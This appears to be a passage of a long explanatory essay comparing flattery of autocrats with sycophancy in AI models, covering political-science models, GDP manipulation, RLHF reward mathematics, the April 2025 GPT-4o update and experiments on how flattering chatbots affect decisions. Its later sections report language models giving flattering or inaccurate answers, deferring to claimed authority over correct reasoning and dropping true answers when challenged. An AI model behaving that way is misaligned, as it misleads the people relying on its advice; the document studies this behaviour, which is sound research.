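Officials differed considerably in how much they flattered, even during Stalin's Great Terror of 1937–38, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to flatter. In *Putin's 'yes men'*, an article about the study, Baturo explains that the governors with most to fear from Putin's decisions flattered him most. Governors approaching reappointment flattered more, as did those from poorer regions. They overpraised Putin and copied his rhetoric, including his preoccupation with Ukraine. Governors with other career options were less likely to flatter, roughly as Zakharov's model of loyalty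 and outside jobs would predict.

Sycophantic officials also stayed in office longer and were more likely to be promoted. This doesn't quite prove that praise helped their careers, because a governor who truly admires Putin may both praise him more and serve him more eagerly. If praise did help, it is puzzling that so many officials did without it. Baturo suggests that lying makes some people more uncomfortable than others, even under a dictator.

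The speeches show only how governors talk about Putin in public, though, and a governor who praises him extravagantly there can still send him accurate budget figures. Baturo says the study can neither confirm nor reject the idea that yes-men led Putin into Ukraine. But it is evidence against the assumption that everyone under an autocrat flatters equally. A ruler who wanted candid advice would have done better to ask a governor who ran a rich region, was several years from reappointment and had a good job waiting elsewhere.

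### How repression could make advice worse

A ruler's sources may also get worse the longer he stays in power. Egorov and Sonin's newer model extends the loyalty–competence trade-off from their 2011 paper over multiple periods. In each period, the ruler is vulnerable to a rival with probability $q$, but he does not know whether he is. He can take a burdensome precaution that keeps him safe. If he is vulnerable and takes no precaution, he loses power.

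His deputy receives a signal about the danger that is right with probability $\theta$, which measures the deputy's competence. A deputy who sees danger can report it and collect his wage $w$. Alternatively, he can assure the ruler that all is well and hope that the rival wins and gives him a reward $R$. If the ruler survives anyway, the deputy suffers a punishment $\pi$. He lies when

$$R>w+\frac{(1-q)(1-\theta)}{q\,\theta}\,(w+\pi).$$

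The right-hand side falls as $\theta$ rises, so a more capable deputy is more likely to betray the ruler, as in the 2011 model. He lies to bring the ruler down, although the lie sounds like flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the ruler's choice. Suppose $q$ is one in five, the wage is 10, the punishment is 100, and the rival's possible rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 40.

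| | Deputy who is right 80% of the time | Deputy who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward above which he lies | 120 | 59 |
| Chance that he hides a danger he has seen | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that the ruler falls | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Chance of a needless precaution | 15% | 6% |

The better deputy raises fewer false alarms but is more dangerous. The ruler should hire him if losing power would be less than about eight times as bad for the ruler as taking one precaution, and otherwise hire the worse deputy.

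Repression makes losing power more dangerous. A ruler who has killed a defeated rival can expect the next winner to kill him, since anyone who spared him would risk dying if he returned to power. He also has no reputation for mercy left to protect, so he kills the next rival too, and the danger persists. Where losers survive, losing is less dangerous, and rulers can risk appointing able advisers. Some losers survived in nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, where 17 of the 54 leaders held the post more than once. A repressive spell can also end by luck, if a leader who has killed rivals dies naturally and two newcomers contest power.

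A ruler can reduce the danger of betrayal by appointing several deputies who would have to act together to betray him. Each deputy is then less willing to take the risk, so the ruler can appoint more competent people than if he relied on one. But higher stakes still lead him to choose less competent advisers.

The table also shows a gap in the model, though. With the worse deputy, the ruler makes more wrong decisions overall but is less likely to fall. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because an abler deputy always saves the ruler money on precautions, so the ruler would reject him only if he made the ruler's fall more likely. Within the power struggle, then, a repressive ruler's extra mistakes are needless precautions, and that doesn't fit the invasion of Ukraine.

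Egorov and Sonin argue that the same weak advisers also serve the ruler in decisions where treason is not an issue, and where their incompetence does damage without making him safer. This is plausible, but they do not derive it from their equations. The disasters that motivate the paper are mostly outside the part of the problem it solves.

The evidence is mixed but generally supports the claim that governance declines over a ruler's tenure. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that autocrats increasingly pursue bad policies towards the end of their rule. Stoner (2023) writes in *The Putin Myth* that the quality of Russian governance had worsened over the previous decade and that the regime had relied more on fear since 2012. Francisco Franco of Spain was an exception, bringing in competent reformers in 1957, almost two decades after winning power. But his regime had become far less repressive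 by then, so his case still fits the model rather well.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

Economic statistics allow a broader test because nearly every government publishes them, including the successful ones. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares countries' reported GDP with nighttime light recorded by satellites, which increases with economic activity and is hard for officials to fake.

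The comparison uses the rate at which reported GDP rises with light (its elasticity). Suppose a 10% increase in light usually goes with a 3% increase in reported GDP in democracies, but about 4% in autocracies. Either autocracies grow in ways that produce less light, or they exaggerate their growth. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. A government that did this every year for 20 years would end up reporting an economy about 31% larger than the real one.

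The gap might exist because autocracies have different economies. An earlier draft of the paper, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), tested whether economic structure, urbanisation, electrification or the quality of the statistical office could explain it, and found that they could not. These tests cannot rule out every other difference, but such differences would not easily explain why the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid.

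Which figures are exaggerated also suggests deliberate manipulation. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade. They mainly inflate the figures for public investment and government consumption.

The 35% estimate is an average that covers many regimes that are not autocracies in the narrow sense, so it can't be used to correct one dictator's figures. The earlier draft sorted countries by the annual scores of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes*.

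A more serious limitation for the question of bad advice is that Martinez measured what governments publish, which may differ from what rulers know. A ruler who inflates growth before an election is deceiving the voters and may know the true figure himself. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the GDP figures were "man-made". The night lights are therefore good evidence that autocracies produce false numbers but only indirect evidence that autocrats believe them.

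### How autocrats check their officials

Li was using one of many methods autocrats have for checking their subordinates. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has studied these methods in communist Bulgaria and China. The secret police reported on public opinion. Citizens wrote letters of complaint about officials, housing and shortages. Journalists prepared secret bulletins for the leaders on what the newspapers could not print. In Dimitrov's account, the complaints were especially useful because people volunteered them and kept writing only while they expected an answer. A drop in complaints could therefore mean that the public had given up on the government.

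Autocrats may tolerate some critical journalism for the same reason. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin argue that a free press tells a dictator which officials are doing their jobs badly, so he can reward and punish them accurately, but it also helps his opponents. A ruler with plenty of oil gets revenue even if his bureaucracy is poor, while one without oil needs competent officials to produce any. The theory therefore predicts less media freedom in oil-rich countries, and the researchers found this in data that followed countries over time, especially among non-democracies.

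The finding suggests that a ruler's ignorance is partly his own choice, since he can get better information by accepting more political risk. In their survey of non-democracies, Egorov and Sonin likewise treat a less efficient bureaucracy as a drawback of restricting the media. Whoever supplies the information, whether a newspaper editor or a deputy, also gains some power over the ruler.

These channels are all unreliable when the people they are supposed to expose can control them. During the Great Leap Forward, for example, Chinese officials intercepted letters. Secret policemen also have superiors to please. Digital monitoring may replace some of these channels, but someone still has to report the results.

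### Democracies are misled too

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded, and inspectors found no such arsenal. Each government had badly misread the other, and War on the Rocks notes that the captured Iraqi files reveal a great deal about the American failure as well as about Saddam.

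A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubts. Nobody needed to threaten the analysts into agreeing with the president. Agreeing probably felt like common sense to them, because Saddam had used such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors, and most experts expected him to have some left.

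The dissenters were in a much better position than their Iraqi counterparts. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement about the nuclear programme in the October document itself. General Eric Shinseki told the Senate before the war that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary contradicted him in public, but Shinseki was not jailed and retired on schedule. The invasion still went ahead, so leaders may ignore advisers even when those advisers are free to disagree.

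Egorov and Sonin write that dictatorships started nearly all wars since 1945, and they treat the invasion of Iraq as a prominent exception. "Nearly all" seems too strong, since Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, and the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. They are more convincing when they point out that the invasion of Iraq went according to plan militarily, and that its enormous costs never threatened political stability at home. Democracies can survive some mistakes that would bring down a dictator. Voters don't always punish such mistakes quickly, either. Americans re-elected George W. Bush in 2004.

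### When a ruler is well informed

The type of regime therefore tells us less about how well informed a ruler is than the famous cases suggest. The same ruler can be well informed about one subject and badly informed about another. Saddam knew a lot about plots in his army but very little about whether it could fight. He had rival services looking for plots, while commanders graded their own units and nearly always reported that morale and training were "good" or "very good".

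A ruler is likely to be badly informed if the person reporting on a result is also responsible for it, no outsider can check the report, and the ruler has already made clear what he hopes to hear. The problem is worse if the person reporting is afraid or lacks other career options. All of these conditions tend to grow with repression and perhaps with time in office, though the evidence that rulers generally become less well informed is weaker than the evidence for the separate causes.

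An autocrat is likely to be well informed about things that quickly become obvious or that foreigners also count, such as exports. He also does better if he has several sources that do not answer to one another, and if people have contradicted him before and kept their jobs. Autocrats can arrange much of this, and some have. But most of these arrangements give someone else the means to embarrass or threaten the ruler, so frightened rulers are likely to avoid them.

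Even a ruler with an excellent source of information can reject it. The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because so many had died in the famine. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the state executed the civil servants in charge. Stalin suppressed the results and ordered a new census for 1939.

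## Whether the causes of human flattery apply to an AI adviser

A language model that had produced the figures of the 1937 Soviet census would have had nothing to fear from Stalin, but the other three causes of flattery could each still affect such a model: selection for loyalty, the consequences of admitting an earlier lie, and reward for agreement.

### Fear and ambition

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares flattery by people with flattery by AI systems. A human flatterer acts on purpose, usually to gain something from a person above him. An AI system has no career or fixed rank, so the paper treats its flattery as a by-product of training data and design choices. AI flattery also normally happens in private, so a chatbot has no equivalent of a minister's fear of being the only one in council to object.

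Training can still leave behaviour that looks like a subordinate's deference. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical licensing questions with a hint that named a wrong answer, and changed only who supposedly believed it. A first-year medical student's opinion had almost no effect. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in one model and to 29% and 34% in the others, although nobody had told the models to rank physicians above students.

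One question described a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. A model correctly reasoned that his urine would contain little bicarbonate, then chose the option a physician had suggested, which listed bicarbonate as high. An official who measures 100 tonnes and reports 200 does much the same. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the physician's suggestion erases the correct answer inside the model, because a classifier that had read the correct letter from the model's internal activity now read the physician's letter instead. That conclusion seems too strong, since the model's written reasoning still contained the correct physiology. The suggestion may have changed only the choice of letter.

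Some deference to a physician is sensible, though not this much. A ruler can have power over rice farmers without knowing anything about rice, and the experiment does not show that models defer to power as they do to expertise. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) is slightly more relevant. Equally capable models deferred unequally to each other when they were labelled as high or low status, but real differences in capability affected deference much more.

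Deference to a person also seems to be separate from deference to a document. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia. In seven of them, a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers. A user who claimed to be an expert usually had less effect. In three models, the researchers then found a pattern of internal activity associated with each kind of deference and removed it. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points but changed agreement with a wrong user much less. Removing the user pattern mainly reduced agreement with a wrong user.

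A developer could therefore stop a model from agreeing with the ruler and still leave it just as likely to believe a governor's falsified harvest report. But the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave way no more often under either kind of pressure than without it, so neither weakness is inevitable.

### Selection for loyalty

An autocrat who dismisses a minister has to find another, and the dismissed minister may join a plot. Replacing a model is much easier. In 2025 OpenAI took around 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to an earlier version of its model, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

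The trade-off between loyalty and competence also looks different for an AI adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler avoids able ministers because they can tell when treason is safe. Nobody can offer a language model a reward for changing sides, so a ruler could use the most capable one available, provided he trusted the people who built and maintained it. The trade-off still applies to those people because they can take bribes.

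The ruler can still select for agreement, and far more thoroughly than he could with ministers. He could put the same hundred questions to ten models in an afternoon and keep the one whose answers he found most convincing, without intending to choose a flatterer. He can also do this with drafts of a single answer. Suppose each draft has a one-in-five chance of agreeing with a mistake of his, and he always picks a draft that agrees if there is one. If the system writes ten independent drafts, he will choose one that repeats his mistake about 89% of the time.

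A ruler's engineers can also change a model directly, whereas no ruler can raise or lower a minister's deference that way. Kumar and Chopra strengthened the pattern associated with trusted sources on questions that contained no source. In four of the five model families they tried, this alone turned between 16% and 59% of correct answers into wrong ones.

Retraining may also introduce flattery that nobody chose. Developers often train a new model on answers written by existing ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the new model's rate of sycophantic agreement closely follows the difference between the rates of the two models that supplied the answers. Each training example looked neutral, and filtering out suspicious ones solved the problem only when the researchers discarded much of the data. A government that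 built its own adviser this way could copy a foreign model's flattery, and an inspector who read the training data would find nothing wrong.

### The cost of admitting an earlier lie

The adviser in Putkaradze's model cannot stop lying, because he would then have to explain his earlier reports. A language model in a new session has no earlier reports to defend unless somebody supplies them. The ruler can start a new session whenever he likes, which is like appointing a new minister each time. If he asks a new session about the harvest every month, a flattering answer in May does not require an even more flattering one in June.

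A minister who has lied holds on to a false figure for too long, whereas language models more often have the opposite fault and may give up a true figure as soon as the ruler questions it. Du and colleagues describe how models take a position and then abandon it when the user objects, even if the objection contains no argument. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied what happens inside a model when the user only asks, "Are you sure?" They found a set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that suppressed the correct first answer. A different set was involved when the user stated an opinion.

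Many assistants keep notes on past conversations, which brings back some of the minister's problem. If the notes record a bumper harvest in May, the assistant may build on it in June. OpenAI has seen cases in which stored information about the user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens generally. The false figure could also return through the ruler's own files if a clerk saves May's answer as an official estimate. The assistant would then read it as a source, even in a fresh session in June, and Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that most models would give it a lot of weight. A ruler who suspected this could delete the notes and the file and ask again.

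### Reward for agreement

The yes-men in Prendergast's model flatter because their boss pays them for matching his opinion and cannot check their answers. Approval training is much closer to this than to anything in Stalin's Moscow. The rater takes the place of the boss, and the score takes the place of pay. The model that learns to predict raters' choices, called the reward model, gives every answer a score $r$. Developers fit the scores so that the difference between two answers predicts how often raters choose the first:

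$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

They then adjust the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a ruler wrongly believes that his collective farms outproduce private ones, and the model can only agree with him or answer accurately. Agreement adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. By the first formula, raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference. If the model starts at even odds and the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/0.1}=e^5$, or about 148, and the trained model agrees with him 99% of the time.

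Much depends on the penalty and on the starting point. The table uses the same reward gap of 0.5 throughout.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After, with penalty weight 1 | With penalty weight 0.2 | With penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 58% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses this process formally and notes that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks. The bottom row is consistent with this, but the row above it shows that the starting model has to be very confident. Under strong training, an error that it made once in a hundred times becomes the trained model's usual answer.

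These figures describe a mathematical limit that assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and real training falls short of it. The reward gap is also an invented number. To measure how often such gaps occur, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

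When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on questions where agreeing had scored higher and less common on questions where correcting had. Optimising for approval therefore exaggerates the raters' existing preference, which isn't always for flattery.

### Strangers as raters, and answers they can check

Most of the raters have never heard the ruler's views on farming. They reward agreement with whatever the user believes, so the bias can favour opposite opinions on the same subject. Göring told one man, Hitler, what he wanted to hear, whereas a model with this bias would agree with both a general who wanted to hold Stalingrad and one who wanted to break out.

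This makes the flattery easier to detect. Suppose a model reports the harvest as the official did, halfway between the measured figure and the one the governor seems to expect. In one session, the governor says he expects 200 and receives the answer 150. In another, he says he expects 60 and receives 80. Changing his stated expectation by 140 moved the answer by 70, so his opinion has half the weight, and the measured figure must be 100. A human official would notice that the governor was repeating the question. The method works only if the weight stays constant and the model doesn't have the governor's real opinion from another source, such as a published production plan.

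Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured flattery in six models by asking each question with the user leaning first one way and then the other. Flattery generally increased as the user sounded more certain, most consistently when the user gave an instruction. In one test, a Llama model choosing the better of two answers was about twice as likely to pick the first when hesitantly told to pick it as when hesitantly told not to. When the instructions sounded certain, it was about 68 times as likely. Phrasing the user's view as a question made almost no difference. A ruler used to giving confident orders would therefore get the most flattery from such a model. However, the questions had no agreed right answers, so the test shows how easily users can sway a model but not how often they lead it into error.

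Unlike Prendergast's boss, raters can also check some answers. Suppose that raters who cannot check an answer choose the agreeing one 75% of the time, while those who can check it do so only 10% of the time. If three raters in ten can check, the agreeing answer wins 55.5% of comparisons. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that initially agrees half the time then ends up agreeing 90% of the time. If half the raters can check, the agreeing answer wins only 42.5% of comparisons, and the trained model agrees 5% of the time. With enough raters who can check answers, the same training reduces flattery instead of increasing it.

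Raters can calculate how many tons a fleet of aircraft can carry, so approval training should do fairly well on that part of the Stalingrad question. But a ruler often most needs to know things nobody can look up, such as whether an enemy will give in or whether a population is loyal, and raters can judge those answers only by their impressions.

Sycophancy may get worse if the ruler rates the model's answers himself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures, but does not test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because he will tend to favour an answer that repeats his own mistake. If this is true, a model trained on a dictator's own reactions would be in almost the same position as Prendergast's employee, whose only boss judges every report by what he already believes.

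### The deer and the horse

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares approval training with a loyalty test at the court of China's Qin dynasty. The historian Sima Qian recorded the story about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, so he had no reason to make the Qin court look good. In 207 BC the chancellor, Zhao Gao, was planning a revolt and wanted to know whether the officials would obey him, so he presented a deer to the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed, asked whether the chancellor was mistaken, and turned to the officials. Some said nothing, some said it was a horse to please Zhao Gao, and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had said "deer" secretly prosecuted, and after that the officials were terrified of him.

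Niu points out that Zhao Gao wanted to find out which officials would follow him against the evidence of their own eyes, and to show all of them that honesty would be punished, rather than to mislead anyone about animals. Niu compares the reward model to the chancellor and calls the match a "precise isomorphism". In this comparison, the reward model gives low scores to answers that correct the user, just as Zhao Gao punished the officials who corrected him, until only compliant answers are left.

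The story of the officials who called a deer a horse is an imprecise precedent for AI flattery. The emperor could see that the animal was a deer and said so, and the officials contradicted him to please someone else. A sycophantic language model, asked the same question by the emperor, would have agreed with him that it was a deer.

Zhao Gao also knew the truth and deliberately demanded a falsehood. His test worked only because nobody could honestly mistake a deer for a horse. Raters would catch an error that obvious, but they often reward other false answers because they cannot tell that the answers are false.

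The comparison works better if someone other than the ruler controls the training. Suppose a security minister picks the raters, and they prefer answers that make his ministry look indispensable. The model would learn the minister's version of events, and the ruler would take it for the view of an impartial machine. Before the ruler sees any candidate models, the minister could even repeat Zhao Gao's test by discarding every one that calls a deer a deer. But this flatters the minister and misleads the ruler, so it is closer to distorted reporting than to what AI sycophancy usually means.

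### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of approval training was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

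A modest change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal favours an accurate answer by 1 point and the users' thumbs favour a flattering one by 1.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the accurate answer leads by 0.5. If the weights are equal, the flattering one leads by 0.25. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the model's rate of flattery goes from under 1% to 92%. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

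OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the users were pleased, and later called this the wrong decision. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It started restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback.

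This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report an experiment that separated their effects, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed less than people usually assume. The episode does fit the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, since ChatGPT's users were doing that. But OpenAI had testers who thought something was wrong and a large public watching, whereas a ruler who judges an adviser by how much he enjoys its answers relies on the ratings of one user, and nobody is in a position to tell him that he has misread them.

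### Training a model to disagree

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter. Bhalla and Gligorić added an instruction not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This made some models slightly less sycophantic but made the Llama model more so. They had much more success with worked examples that led a model to consider what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. These brought their measure of sycophancy close to zero in most models. But Claude Haiku, which already tended to contradict users, did so even more, and reflexive disagreement is no more informative than reflexive agreement. At the extreme, it said yes less than half as often to users who suggested yes as to users who suggested no.

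A more lasting remedy has to change the training. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes giving less weight to users' satisfaction where it conflicts with a needed correction, and rewarding disagreement when the facts warrant it. Someone then has to determine when the facts warrant disagreement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that most existing methods rely on questions with known answers, and that researchers have done much less about flattery on questions without them.

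Reward models can favour a user's mistake even when a question has a known correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, using only questions on which the reward model had given the correct answer its highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. One that led a public ranking of reward models did so in 31%. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded for agreeing with mistakes that the reward model can otherwise recognise.

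Fein and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias toward agreeing with users by finding the direction in its internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and deleting it. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, this reduced one model's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16%. But it also reduced helpful agreement, where the user was right and the reward model was wrong, from 57% to 16.8%. With another reward model, on school mathematics, helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and agreement with wrong users rose. The same kind of correction had worked well on simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers.

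Agreement is harder to correct because a user's opinion is often evidence. In the harvest example, the honest report was 110 and the flatterer's was 150, but a model trained to ignore the governor would report 100. Ignoring him makes that report slightly less accurate, because he has only glanced at the fields. The error would be much larger on a subject he knew well, such as which of his generals had quarrelled. Good training would have to teach a model how much weight to give each opinion, which is much harder than teaching it to resist user opinions.

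*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a more careful correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from making them more common. In the example of the collective farms, the right amount is 0.5, and the model still tells the ruler that he is right half the time, as it did before training. The correction also applies only where the user's belief is false, so the developers have to know which beliefs are false. An ideological ruler's engineers may not be free to label as false the belief that collective farms outproduce private ones.

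## What experiments show about AI flattery and decisions

A model can flatter its user without leading him into a bad decision, because he may discount the praise or learn something useful from the rest of the answer. Most research has measured what models write or what people believe after reading it. A broad test of what people then choose appeared in May 2026, and its result contradicted most experts' predictions.

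### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans online and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The researchers took the set from earlier research, so they could not choose tasks to suit a desired result. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Most paid real money.

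Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided alone. In the others, they chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary consumer product. The other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. An average of 62% of its arguments supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Even so, people moved away from their leanings. Among people who decided alone, those leaning towards a higher number ended up 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) above those leaning towards a lower one. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the first group came down by 0.11 standard deviations and the second went up by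 0.10. The gap between them shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even borderline evidence of the opposite effect.

More flattery weakened the effect. The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller than with no chat, a difference that could easily be chance. So flattery did influence people, but even a chatbot told to build up their confidence did not widen the gap on average.

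Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% expected it to push people further towards their leanings. Only six expected both that the chatbot would pull people back and that flattery would work against this pull. The survey used a slightly different measure of the effect, on which the gap shrank by 0.13 instead of 0.22.

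### How a flattering adviser can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful content outweighed its flattery. A person who leans towards a choice has usually already thought of the reasons for it, so an argument against it is more likely to be new to him.

Suppose a minister who favours building a dam has already thought of 80% of the arguments for it and 20% of those against. If a chatbot gives him ten arguments and 62% of them support the dam, about 1.2 of the supporting arguments and 3.0 of the opposing ones will be new to him. Most of the arguments support his view, but more of the new ones oppose it. If 77% support the dam, the new ones almost balance, at 1.5 for and 1.8 against. The new arguments would push him further towards the dam only if the share went above 80%.

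The minister's 80% and 20% are invented, but the example shows how a biased adviser can have a moderating effect. It also suggests that a ruler surrounded by yes-men could learn more than most people from a mildly flattering chatbot. If he had heard 95% of the arguments for the dam and only 5% of those against it, the same ten arguments would include 0.3 new ones for it and 3.6 against. This assumes that the chatbot knows the objections his staff have kept from him and that he considers new arguments fairly.

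The experiment offers some direct support for this reading. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than those who decided alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also considered whether obvious flattery had backfired by making people suspicious, but if it had, more flattery should have pulled them back further. Random noise in people's answers may have contributed in the yes-or-no tasks, but it would not have made anyone more accurate.

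The explanation is weaker where no answer is correct. For example, someone who moves towards the middle on how much to give a stranger has not obviously made a better decision. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that participants also became more certain of their choices, and take this as a sign of learning. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A ruler who judged advisers by how certain they made him feel might well choose the worse one.

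### Private quarrels and political attitudes

Other experiments have found harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began with 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of them were. On average, eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

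In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI response that either affirmed their conduct or shared the forum's view. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at two points for feeling in the right and 28% for willingness to repair.

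People also rated the flattering responses 9% higher in quality. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, which describes the later version of the study in *Science*, participants thought the flattering and non-flattering chatbots were equally objective. The flattery was often hard to spot. When one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model attributed this to a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

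*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions, while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

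*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which agrees fairly well with Conlon and Schwardmann's result for ordinary models.

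A later experiment separated the effects of validation and information. Flattering chatbots made attitudes more extreme than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of a chatbot's arguments predicted people's choices better than its praise did. A ruler who only ordered his adviser to stop complimenting him would therefore still receive one-sided facts and arguments, which are the more dangerous part of flattery.

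### False certainty from true examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how biased evidence could mislead a sensible person. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Participants guessed the rule, saw another set of numbers from a chatbot and guessed again, over three rounds. Many people guess something like "numbers rising by two", but the rule was that all three numbers were even.

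Someone who has guessed "rising by two" learns little from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both his guess and the real rule. An example such as 2, 8, 14 would show him that he was wrong. The chatbots chose their examples in different ways:

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random examples of the real rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
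| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model did about as badly as the one with instructions to confirm people's guesses, and both left people surer of themselves.

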